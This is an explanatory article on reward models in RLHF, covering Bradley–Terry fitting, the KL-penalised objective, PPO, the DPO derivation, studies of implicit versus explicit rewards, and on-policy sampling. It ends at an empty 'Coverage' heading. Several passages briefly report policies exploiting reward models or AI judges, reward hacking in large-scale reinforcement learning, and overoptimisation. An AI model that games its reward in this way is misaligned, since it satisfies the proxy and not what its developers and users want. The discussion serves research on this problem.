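# Reward Models in RLHF: Computational Cost, On-Policy Sampling and Reward Hacking Outside the Training Distribution

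## How does reinforcement learning from human feedback work?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers apply it to language models after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a large body of text. Predicting text is a different task from following instructions helpfully, and a model with only pre-training often makes up facts or ignores what the user asked for. RLHF supplies a signal about what users want. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any response a single numerical score. The language model then generates its own responses, and training adjusts it to produce ones that score higher.

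RLHF takes some of its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The policy is the language model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reward model's score is called the proxy reward because it only approximates the true reward, which is what people want from a response.

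### Origins

The method began outside language, with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. Having people supply the reward directly would have taken far too much of their time, since such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A reward model learned from their choices supplied it instead, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

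*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) applied RLHF to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a pretrained language model. For simple changes of style, such as more cheerful continuations of a story, 5,000 human comparisons were enough. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

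Later work treats the method used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT as the standard version of RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this method, which trained the model on all kinds of instructions. Labellers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The pipeline has three stages, and most of the numbers below come from its published settings.

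### From demonstrations to comparisons

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors write good responses to prompts, and the pretrained model is trained to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. The resulting model follows instructions tolerably well. It becomes the starting point for the policy, and a frozen copy serves as the reference model, which the policy must stay fairly close to.

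The second stage trains the reward model. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs, so there were many more comparisons than prompts. Most of the responses came from supervised models, and some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. The reward model therefore learned mainly from text like the starting model's.

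Engineers make a reward model from a language model by replacing its final layer, which turns the network's internal representation into next-token probabilities, with a layer that outputs one number. They then train the network so that these numbers agree with the labellers' choices.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

A choice between two responses contains no score, so the fitting needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the response that the labeller preferred, $y_l$ for the other response, and $r(x,y)$ for the score. Let $s_w=r(x,y_w)$ and $s_l=r(x,y_l)$ be the scores of the two responses. The model sets the probability of the labeller's choice to

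$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{s_w}}{e^{s_w}+e^{s_l}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_w-s_l)}}=\sigma(s_w-s_l).$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{s_w}$ gives the second fraction, and the sigmoid function, $\sigma$, is shorthand for that second form. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

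If two responses score 2 and 1, the gap is 1, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the prediction at 73%, because the factor $e^{100}$ cancels in $e^{102}/(e^{102}+e^{101})$.

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) states that the absolute level is not identifiable from the data. Labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, so a different constant could be added to the scores for each prompt without changing any prediction. Ouyang and colleagues set the level by shifting all scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

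The loss follows from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the parameters under which the recorded choices are most probable. Multiply the predicted probabilities of all the choices in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, take the logarithm so that the product becomes a sum, reverse the sign so that lower is better, and average:

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

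With scores of 2 and 1, the pair contributes 0.31 to the loss if the labeller chose the first response and 1.31 if the labeller chose the second. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is $\sigma(\text{gap})-1$, so a pair pushes the scores apart about a tenth as strongly when the model already gives the labeller's choice a probability of 95% as when it gives it 50%. If people choose the first response in 73 of 100 comparisons, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1. The gap therefore reflects how predictable people's choice is, so a small flaw that every labeller notices can produce a larger gap than a serious one that most miss.

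InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. Those results are respectable given how often labellers disagree. But the test used the same pool of responses throughout, so it doesn't measure the reward models' accuracy on responses that a policy produces after long training against their scores.

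### The objective of the third stage

Reinforcement learning now adjusts the policy to raise the proxy reward, minus a charge for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of training prompts, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, and $r$ is the reward model, now frozen. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses that the policy generates, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The coefficient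 $\beta$ is the number of points subtracted from the score for each nat. InstructGPT used $\beta=0.02$, so a response that was $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times more likely under the policy than under the reference model lost 0.2 points.

Stiennon and colleagues use the KL penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep its output close to the responses that the reward model was trained on. InstructGPT's full objective also rewarded the policy for predicting ordinary pre-training text, because reinforcement learning alone had lowered the policy's scores on several public language benchmarks.

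The best possible policy under this objective has an exact formula:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving the formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$ for each prompt. The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi^{*}$, so $\pi^{*}$ maximizes the objective.

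The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. If one response scores a point higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is 2.7 at $\beta=1$. It is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$, which Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, and around $5\times10^{21}$ at InstructGPT's 0.02. At the two lower settings, the exact optimum would put nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring responses the reference model can produce, even if those scores were too high. Training usually stops well short of that point. In a test task with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap from the optimum after two million generated continuations, although more training largely closed it. How far a policy moves from the reference model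 therefore depends on the length of training as well as on $\beta$.

The formula can't be applied directly because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. Even the 24-token continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, allow about $10^{113}$ possible responses. RLHF instead approaches the optimum by trial and error. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rearranges the same formula to train on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

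### One prompt through one step of PPO

The classic algorithm for the third stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The example below uses the prompt "Write a story about a wise frog", from InstructGPT's labelling instructions. The settings are also InstructGPT's, but the scores are invented.

The policy generates a story token by token, and the software stores the probability the policy gave each token. The reward model then processes the prompt and the story and outputs one score, say 1.2. It scores only finished stories. The reference model computes probabilities for the same tokens. Suppose the logarithms of the ratios between the two models' probabilities add up to 15 nats. At $\beta=0.02$, the penalty is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.3$, spread over the tokens where the models differ, and the story's total reward is $1.2 - 0.3 = 0.9$.

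Whether 0.9 is a good score depends on the prompt, since almost any response to some prompts scores highly. PPO therefore trains another model, the critic, to predict the expected reward from any point in a response. If the critic predicted 0.5 at the start of the story, the story's advantage is 0.4, the difference between its actual and predicted reward. PPO also uses the critic's predictions at later points to estimate an advantage for each token, so a weak passage in a good story can still get a negative advantage. Stiennon and colleagues initialized the critic as a copy of the reward model and kept its parameters separate from the policy's, because updates to shared parameters could damage the policy early in training. Each training step now involves four models: the policy, the reward model, the critic and the reference model.

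The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, within limits. Let $\rho_t$ be the current policy's probability for token $t$ divided by the probability stored at generation, and $\hat{A}_t$ the estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),$$

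where the clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. InstructGPT set $\epsilon=0.2$. For a token with a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the token is 1.2 times as likely as before, and further increases gain nothing. For a negative advantage the gain stops at 0.8. If the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the pull back remains at full strength. The clip limits a single update relative to the policy of a moment ago. Distance from the reference model is a separate matter, which the KL charge controls across the whole run.

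Each round trained InstructGPT on 512 responses, in eight groups of 64, with one pass over each response. The updated policy then generated the next 512. This is called on-policy sampling because the responses come from the current version of the policy. The whole run took 500 rounds and covered 256,000 responses, about eight for each of its 31,000 prompts. The reward model supplied every reward in this stage, without ratings from labellers. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the second and third stages, collecting new comparisons on the current best policy and training a new reward model on them.

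A reward model can also improve responses without reinforcement learning. In best-of-$n$, the language model generates $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the language model's parameters, so choosing the best of 16 responses means generating 16 for every prompt.

### Present use

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, classes this kind of selection as test-time guidance. The other uses of reward models it covers are producing synthetic training data and reinforcement learning itself. It is harder to establish how common reinforcement learning remains. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) describes RLHF as "currently the predominant strategy" for aligning language models with human preferences, but the claim appears in the background section and isn't supported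 by a survey of practice.

A learned reward model is unnecessary when a program can check the answer. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of mathematics, where software can compare an answer with the known solution or pass a proof to a formal solver. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning relies on such checks throughout. Every prompt has an unambiguous test of correctness, so its developers avoided a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

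No program can run a comparable test on the tone of a reply or the quality of advice. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe published in September, includes an RLHF stage with a learned reward model, but unlike InstructGPT's developers, its developers hired no labellers. They used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, to score the policy's new responses to prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, with a penalty for length. They did not use the dataset's recorded human preferences in this stage.

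## Why train a separate reward model, and can it be left out?

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response the policy generates. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) explain in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF trains a reward model to provide these scores because policy optimisation keeps sampling massive numbers of responses, and direct human feedback is too expensive to collect in real time.

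### The labelling budget

For InstructGPT, the human comparisons probably outnumbered the responses sampled in a single reinforcement learning run. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,207 prompts, or between 133,000 and 299,000 responses in total, which gives between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties are removed. Ouyang and colleagues put the number of pairs an order of magnitude above the number of prompts, while one run sampled 256,000 responses.

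Counting pairs overstates how much information the labellers provided, because pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated. When the developers shuffled all the pairs together and treated each as a separate example, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. Even so, the labellers had read roughly as many responses as one run generated, so the number of responses alone does not explain why they could not have scored the run themselves.

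Timing is a bigger obstacle. In each of the run's 500 rounds, the policy could not be updated until 512 new responses had been scored. If a person needed one minute to score each response, InstructGPT's team of about 40 contractors would have spent about 13 minutes on each round and more than 100 hours on the whole run, with the hardware idle for most of that time. The contractors' paid work would have totaled about 4,300 hours.

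Those scores would also be useless for the next run, which generates different responses, but a reward model can be reused. Ouyang and colleagues trained one 6-billion-parameter reward model and used it for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, each trained with and without the extra pre-training text. That makes six runs and about 1.5 million scored responses from one set of rankings. They also used the reward model's scores to choose between versions of the supervised models, because the scores predicted human preferences better than validation loss did.

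### Deriving DPO

Human comparisons can also train the policy directly. *Direct Preference Optimization* starts from the exact formula for the optimal policy, $\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$.

RLHF uses a known reward $r$ to find an unknown policy $\pi^{*}$. DPO reads the formula in the other direction and asks which reward would make a given policy optimal. Taking logarithms and solving for $r$ gives

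$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is impractical to compute, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' scores, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both. It cancels:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

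The final step replaces $\pi^{*}$ with the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$. Write $\hat{r}_\theta(x,y)$ for $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which is known as the policy's implicit reward. Putting it into the reward model's loss gives, for a dataset of $N$ comparisons,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-\hat{r}_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

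The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities a language model assigns to responses already in the dataset. Training therefore needs no sampling, critic or separate reward model, so it takes much less compute. The KL penalty is no longer a separate term, because including the reference model in the loss builds in the constraint (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025).

The implicit reward is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the predicted probability of each human choice is 50%. If $\beta=0.1$ and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 4 nats and lowers that of the rejected one by 6, the implicit rewards are 0.4 and −0.6. The gap of 1 gives a predicted probability of 73%, as it would for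 a reward model with the same gap.

The gap would also be 1 if the log-probability of the preferred response fell by 2 nats and that of the rejected one fell by 12. DPO's loss can therefore fall while both responses become less likely. The probability they lose goes to other responses, possibly ones that no labeller compared. The loss doesn't score those responses, so DPO can overoptimise too.

### What the equivalence assumes

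Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy under idealised conditions. Both methods must fit the same comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model and minimise their losses exactly. The reward model and the policy's log-probabilities must be able to represent the same set of reward functions. If the objective includes a reference model, the policy network must also be able to represent the best policy, and the reinforcement learning stage must find it.

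The proof holds regardless of how many comparisons there are or how well they cover the possible responses. This makes the reward model seem unnecessary. It cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it, and using it to score fresh responses adds no human judgments. If RLHF does better than DPO on the same comparisons, either one of the assumptions must fail or the two methods must learn differently from limited data.

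These assumptions don't fully hold in practice. Neither method reaches an exact optimum, and a reward model is often a different size from the policy. The Bradley–Terry model also may not fit a dataset that pools many people's choices. Swamy and colleagues point out that raters who disagree can produce cycles, in which the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Giving each response a single score can't reproduce a cycle, whether the scores come from an explicit reward model or a policy.

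### Tests of the implicit reward on shifted data

*Direct Preference Optimization* left open how a DPO policy would generalise outside its training data compared with a policy trained on an explicit reward. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of the reward itself in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference data, using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, and measured how often each gave the preferred response the higher score.

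On held-out data from the training source, the explicit reward model and the implicit reward performed about equally, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%. Across five settings with distribution shift, the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most. These differences were modest but consistent in direction.

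Data from another source usually differs in both its prompts and its responses, so Lin and colleagues also changed each separately, using Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the prompts but had versions of Llama-3-8B write new responses, which GPT-4 compared. The explicit reward model did better in both tests. Changing the responses is closer to what happens in RLHF, where the prompts can stay the same while the policy's responses drift away from those that people compared.

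They then tested whether the difference affected a trained policy. Starting from a Gemma-2B model already trained with DPO, they generated new responses, ranked them with one of the two rewards, trained on the rankings and repeated the process. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the DPO model had a length-corrected win rate of 10.1%. Two rounds of further training raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward. The experiment used one small model and one benchmark, and the study did not cover code or reasoning.

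### Is judging easier to learn than generating?

Swamy and colleagues argue that an explicit reward model has an advantage because recognising a good response can be simpler than producing one, so a network can learn to do it from fewer comparisons.

They illustrate the idea with a maze. A few examples of successful routes, each preferred to any failed attempt, are enough to teach a judge that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Learning to walk the maze from comparisons, however, would take examples that show the best direction at every junction.

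For a language model, the junctions are the points between tokens. Let $s$ be the prompt and the tokens written so far, and let $a$ be a possible next token. With $\beta=1$ and no reference model, the best policy chooses tokens according to

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}},\qquad Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}(s,a)}e^{r(x,y)},$$

where $\mathcal{Y}(s,a)$ is the set of all complete responses that begin with $s$ followed by $a$. The value $Q$ of a single token combines the rewards of every way of finishing the response. An explicit reward model has to learn only $r$, the score of finished text. DPO adjusts the next-token probabilities themselves, so it has to learn $Q$ from the comparisons.

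In principle each can be calculated from the other. Getting the policy from $Q$ takes one line of arithmetic, but getting it from $r$ requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. On this account, RLHF uses the scarce human data to learn the simpler function, then uses computation to derive the policy. Swamy and colleagues also assume that neural networks tend to find simple functions with less data, even when the network is large enough to represent complicated ones. If so, RLHF searches only among policies that are optimal for some fairly simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

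They tested the idea on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Each reward model started from the same supervised checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same comparisons. The reward models improved policies that DPO had already trained on those comparisons, without new human data.

Several other results fit the explanation. Reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries in best-of-$n$ almost as well as reward models of the policy's size, and much larger ones brought no clear benefit. In earlier preliminary experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, 6-billion-parameter reward models led to policies as strong as those from 175-billion-parameter ones. Swamy and colleagues also found that explicit reward models predicted held-out preferences better than implicit ones, even on data like the training data. Even a DPO policy's own implicit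 reward could pick out better summaries from that policy's samples, so the model was somewhat better at judging summaries than at writing them.

Two further experiments removed the supposed difference in difficulty between generating and judging. The first asked for two-word summaries. With so few tokens to choose, generating should be about as easy as judging, and the reward model's advantage shrank to about one percentage point of win rate at most. The second replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a formula that measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary written by a person. Anyone with the reference summary could score other summaries against it, but could also get a perfect score by copying it. In this experiment the reward model gave no improvement, although there was room for some, since a second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly.

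The explanation predicts both results, but each has another possible cause. Two-word summaries may leave little quality to gain by any method. The ROUGE-L reward depends on a reference text that the reward model does not see, so the reward model's scores may have been inaccurate, and an inaccurate reward model would fail to help under almost any theory. The experiments also cover only summarisation, and GPT-4o judged most of them. The explanation implies that the advantage should disappear with unlimited human data. The advantage stayed at 10 to 12 points of win rate across the dataset sizes that Swamy and colleagues tried, so that prediction remains untested.

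### Sensitivity to wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, reject one version of this explanation, that an implicit reward is inaccurate because the same network must also learn to generate correct answers. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ points above every incorrect one without the policy's probability of giving a correct answer rising by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If that factor is 22,000 and the reference model answers correctly once in a trillion attempts, the trained model could separate right from wrong perfectly and still be correct only about twice in 100 million attempts.

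Their experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. After Pythia-1B was trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes, its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model, but Pythia-1B generated no valid routes.

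So having to generate responses as well doesn't by itself make a model's implicit reward inaccurate. The experiment still supports a separate concern about leaving out the reward model, because near-perfect accuracy on the comparisons did not produce a usable policy. However, the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning would have found the routes.

Razin and colleagues trace the weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence on exact wording. They analyse one training step on a pair $(y_w,y_l)$ and ask how it changes the score of some other response $\bar{y}$ to a prompt $\bar{x}$. If only the final layer of an explicit reward model changes, then for a small step

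$$\Delta r(\bar{x},\bar{y})=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle.$$

Here $h$ is the network's internal representation of a prompt and response, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g$ is a positive number that shrinks as the model assigns a higher probability to the human's choice. A term in angle brackets measures how closely two representations align. The new response's score rises if its representation is more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's. These representations tend to reflect meaning, so if the new response paraphrases the preferred one, its score should rise too.

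The corresponding formula for an implicit reward also depends on whether individual tokens match. Suppose the preferred response begins with "Yes" and a paraphrase begins with "Certainly". Next-token probabilities add up to one, so training that makes "Yes" more likely can make "Certainly" less likely and lower the paraphrase's score.

Razin and colleagues produced this effect in a small experiment. They took statements that a language model could agree or disagree with, and wrote four responses that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. Explicit reward models and implicit rewards both learned to rank these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit rewards were right about 2% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so training had reversed the ranking.

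The contrast is smaller on realistic data. For the larger comparison, they trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preferences about chat responses. The explicit reward models were more accurate on the ordinary test set. They also held up better when GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish, though their accuracy still fell. On mathematics and code, the implicit rewards did as well or better.

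That last result qualifies Lin and colleagues' finding that explicit reward models generalise better. Their shifted data were mainly chat, summaries and answers to general questions, where the wording changed but the task often stayed similar. Moving from chat to mathematics changes the task itself, and there the explicit model's advantage disappeared. The later work replicates the 2024 result for changes of wording but not for every kind of unfamiliar data. All three groups used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of the effect in much larger models is uncertain.

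### Automatic checks, judges and rubrics

DPO needs no reward model because it doesn't require scoring new responses. Developers can also keep reinforcement learning and get the scores from another source. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists tests, verifiers, constitutional rules and new preference judgments among the possible sources of feedback on a model's own responses.

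The most direct substitute for a reward model is an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running code against tests. DeepSeek used such checks to train the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model released in 2025. It avoided neural reward models because it had found that they may suffer from reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would take extra resources and complicate the pipeline.

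A check is useful only to the extent that it measures what people want. ROUGE-L is automatic and needs no training, but it gives a low score to an excellent summary that uses different words from the reference. Similarly, a test of the final answer can pass a solution whose reasoning is wrong.

Many requests have no answer to check. Among the prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model dataset, open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%, while classification and question answering, which suit automatic metrics better, made up about 18%. One of the paper's example prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. A program can count the ideas but can't measure whether they would help. About 26% of the training prompts contained explicit constraints, and some of these, such as a two-paragraph limit, are easy to enforce automatically, but the rest of the response still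 has to be judged for quality.

Another language model can make that judgment. Swamy and colleagues gave GPT-4o a forum post and two summaries, and asked it to compare the summaries' accuracy, coverage and coherence in one sentence, then name the better one. Developers can use such verdicts instead of human labels to train a reward model, or use them directly as the reward. A model acting as a judge can also produce a numerical score. In one method that Razin and colleagues studied, the reward is the probability that a language model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is good. They trained these judges on preference data too, and found that their main conclusions about explicit reward models also applied to the judges.

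A judge of this kind is still a learned proxy, with errors that a policy can exploit. Swamy and colleagues checked whether their policies were doing well by exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, using a measure that did not involve GPT-4o, and training with the reward model still had an advantage. Using a judge as the reward also means running it on every sampled response, which can take more compute than running a small reward model if the judge is large or writes out its reasoning.

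Written rubrics make the judge's criteria explicit. A rubric for a story about a wise frog might give one point for a frog as the main character, two for a decision that shows wisdom and one for a proper ending. A language model scores each item separately, and software adds up the points. Constitutional rules are similar, but one set of general principles covers many prompts.

InstructGPT's labellers already worked with written criteria: their final evaluation instructions defined helpful, truthful and harmless responses and explained how to weigh these qualities. Labellers also answered yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it followed the instruction and met the stated constraints. A rubric turns questions like these into a reward, which makes it easier to see why a response scored well. However, the reward may not reflect qualities that the rubric's writer left out,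 and a language model has to grade the response on each criterion.

DeepSeek-R1's developers still used learned reward models in a later stage of training that included general requests. These models captured human preferences in cases that automatic checks could not settle.

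## Does the model have to learn from its own fresh responses?

Standard RLHF generates new responses during training because the gradient of the expected reward is an average over the current policy's own responses. Generating text takes a lot of time, which developers could save by training on stored responses, as DPO does, if the results were as good.

### The policy gradient

Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters. Take a single prompt $x$ and leave out the KL penalty for now. The expected reward and its gradient are

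$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y),\qquad \nabla J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The second sum runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it directly. But the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, and substituting this turns the sum into an average:

$$\nabla J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

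The policy generates some responses, and for each one the software finds the change in parameters that would make it more likely, then weights that change by the score. The mean of these weighted changes estimates an average over $\pi_\theta$, so the samples must come from the model with its current parameters. An update changes the parameters, so the old batch no longer comes from the right distribution.

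The KL penalty only changes the score, from $r(x,y)$ to $r(x,y)-\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Differentiating the penalty also produces the term $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$, but this equals $\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta$, which is zero because probabilities always add up to one.

For the same reason, subtracting a constant from every score leaves the average gradient unchanged. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, explain that this makes the gradient estimate less noisy. It also gives below-average responses a negative weight, so training makes them less likely. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, uses each response for one update and then discards it.

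### Reusing older responses

Suppose an earlier version of the policy, $\mu$, generated the responses. For any quantity $f(y)$, multiplying and dividing by $\mu(y\mid x)$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,f(y)\right].$$

The fraction is the importance ratio. A response that is three times as likely under the new policy as under $\mu$ gets three times the weight. This makes the estimate correct on average, as long as $\mu$ can generate every response that the new policy can.

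The estimate can still be very noisy. Suppose every token is a choice between two words. The old policy gives each word a probability of 50%, while the new one gives them 60% and 40%. Each token's ratio is then 1.2 or 0.8, with a mean of 1 and a mean square of $(1.2^2+0.8^2)/2=1.04$. The ratio for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the choices are independent, the mean stays at 1 but the variance for $T$ tokens is $1.04^T-1$.

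| Tokens in the response | Variance of the ratio | Fresh responses that 512 old ones are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 346 |
| 50 | 6.1 | 72 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 2,550 | 0.2 |

The last column divides the number of samples by one plus the variance, a statistical rule of thumb. At 100 tokens, the KL divergence between the two policies is only 2 nats, but half of the old responses already have a ratio of 0.13 or less. About one in 570 has a ratio of 57 or more, so a single response can dominate a batch of 512.

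PPO avoids this product by using a separate ratio for each token, and it clips these ratios to keep the weights near 1. The resulting gradient is approximate and becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the version that generated the responses.

### Fresh responses and fresh labels

"On-policy" and "off-policy" describe which model generated a response. Off-policy responses come from any model other than the current policy, including an earlier version of it. "Online" and "offline" describe whether new responses arrive during training. Neither pair specifies who judges the responses.

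| Training method | Model that generated the responses | New responses during training? | Source of the labels or scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's PPO stage | Current policy | Yes | Reward model trained beforehand |
| DPO on a public dataset | Usually other models | No | People or AI judges, beforehand |
| DPO on one batch from the starting policy | Starting policy | No | Often a reward model, beforehand |
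| DPO in repeated rounds | Policy at the start of each round | Yes | Reward model, AI judge or people |

A batch of responses from the starting policy is on-policy for the first update and gradually becomes off-policy. Training can also be online and slightly off-policy, for example when one group of processors generates responses while another updates the policy.

Ordinary RLHF trains the policy on fresh responses, but scores them with a reward model learned from a fixed dataset of human judgments. Tajwar and colleagues therefore class it as a form of offline reinforcement learning.

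### Coverage

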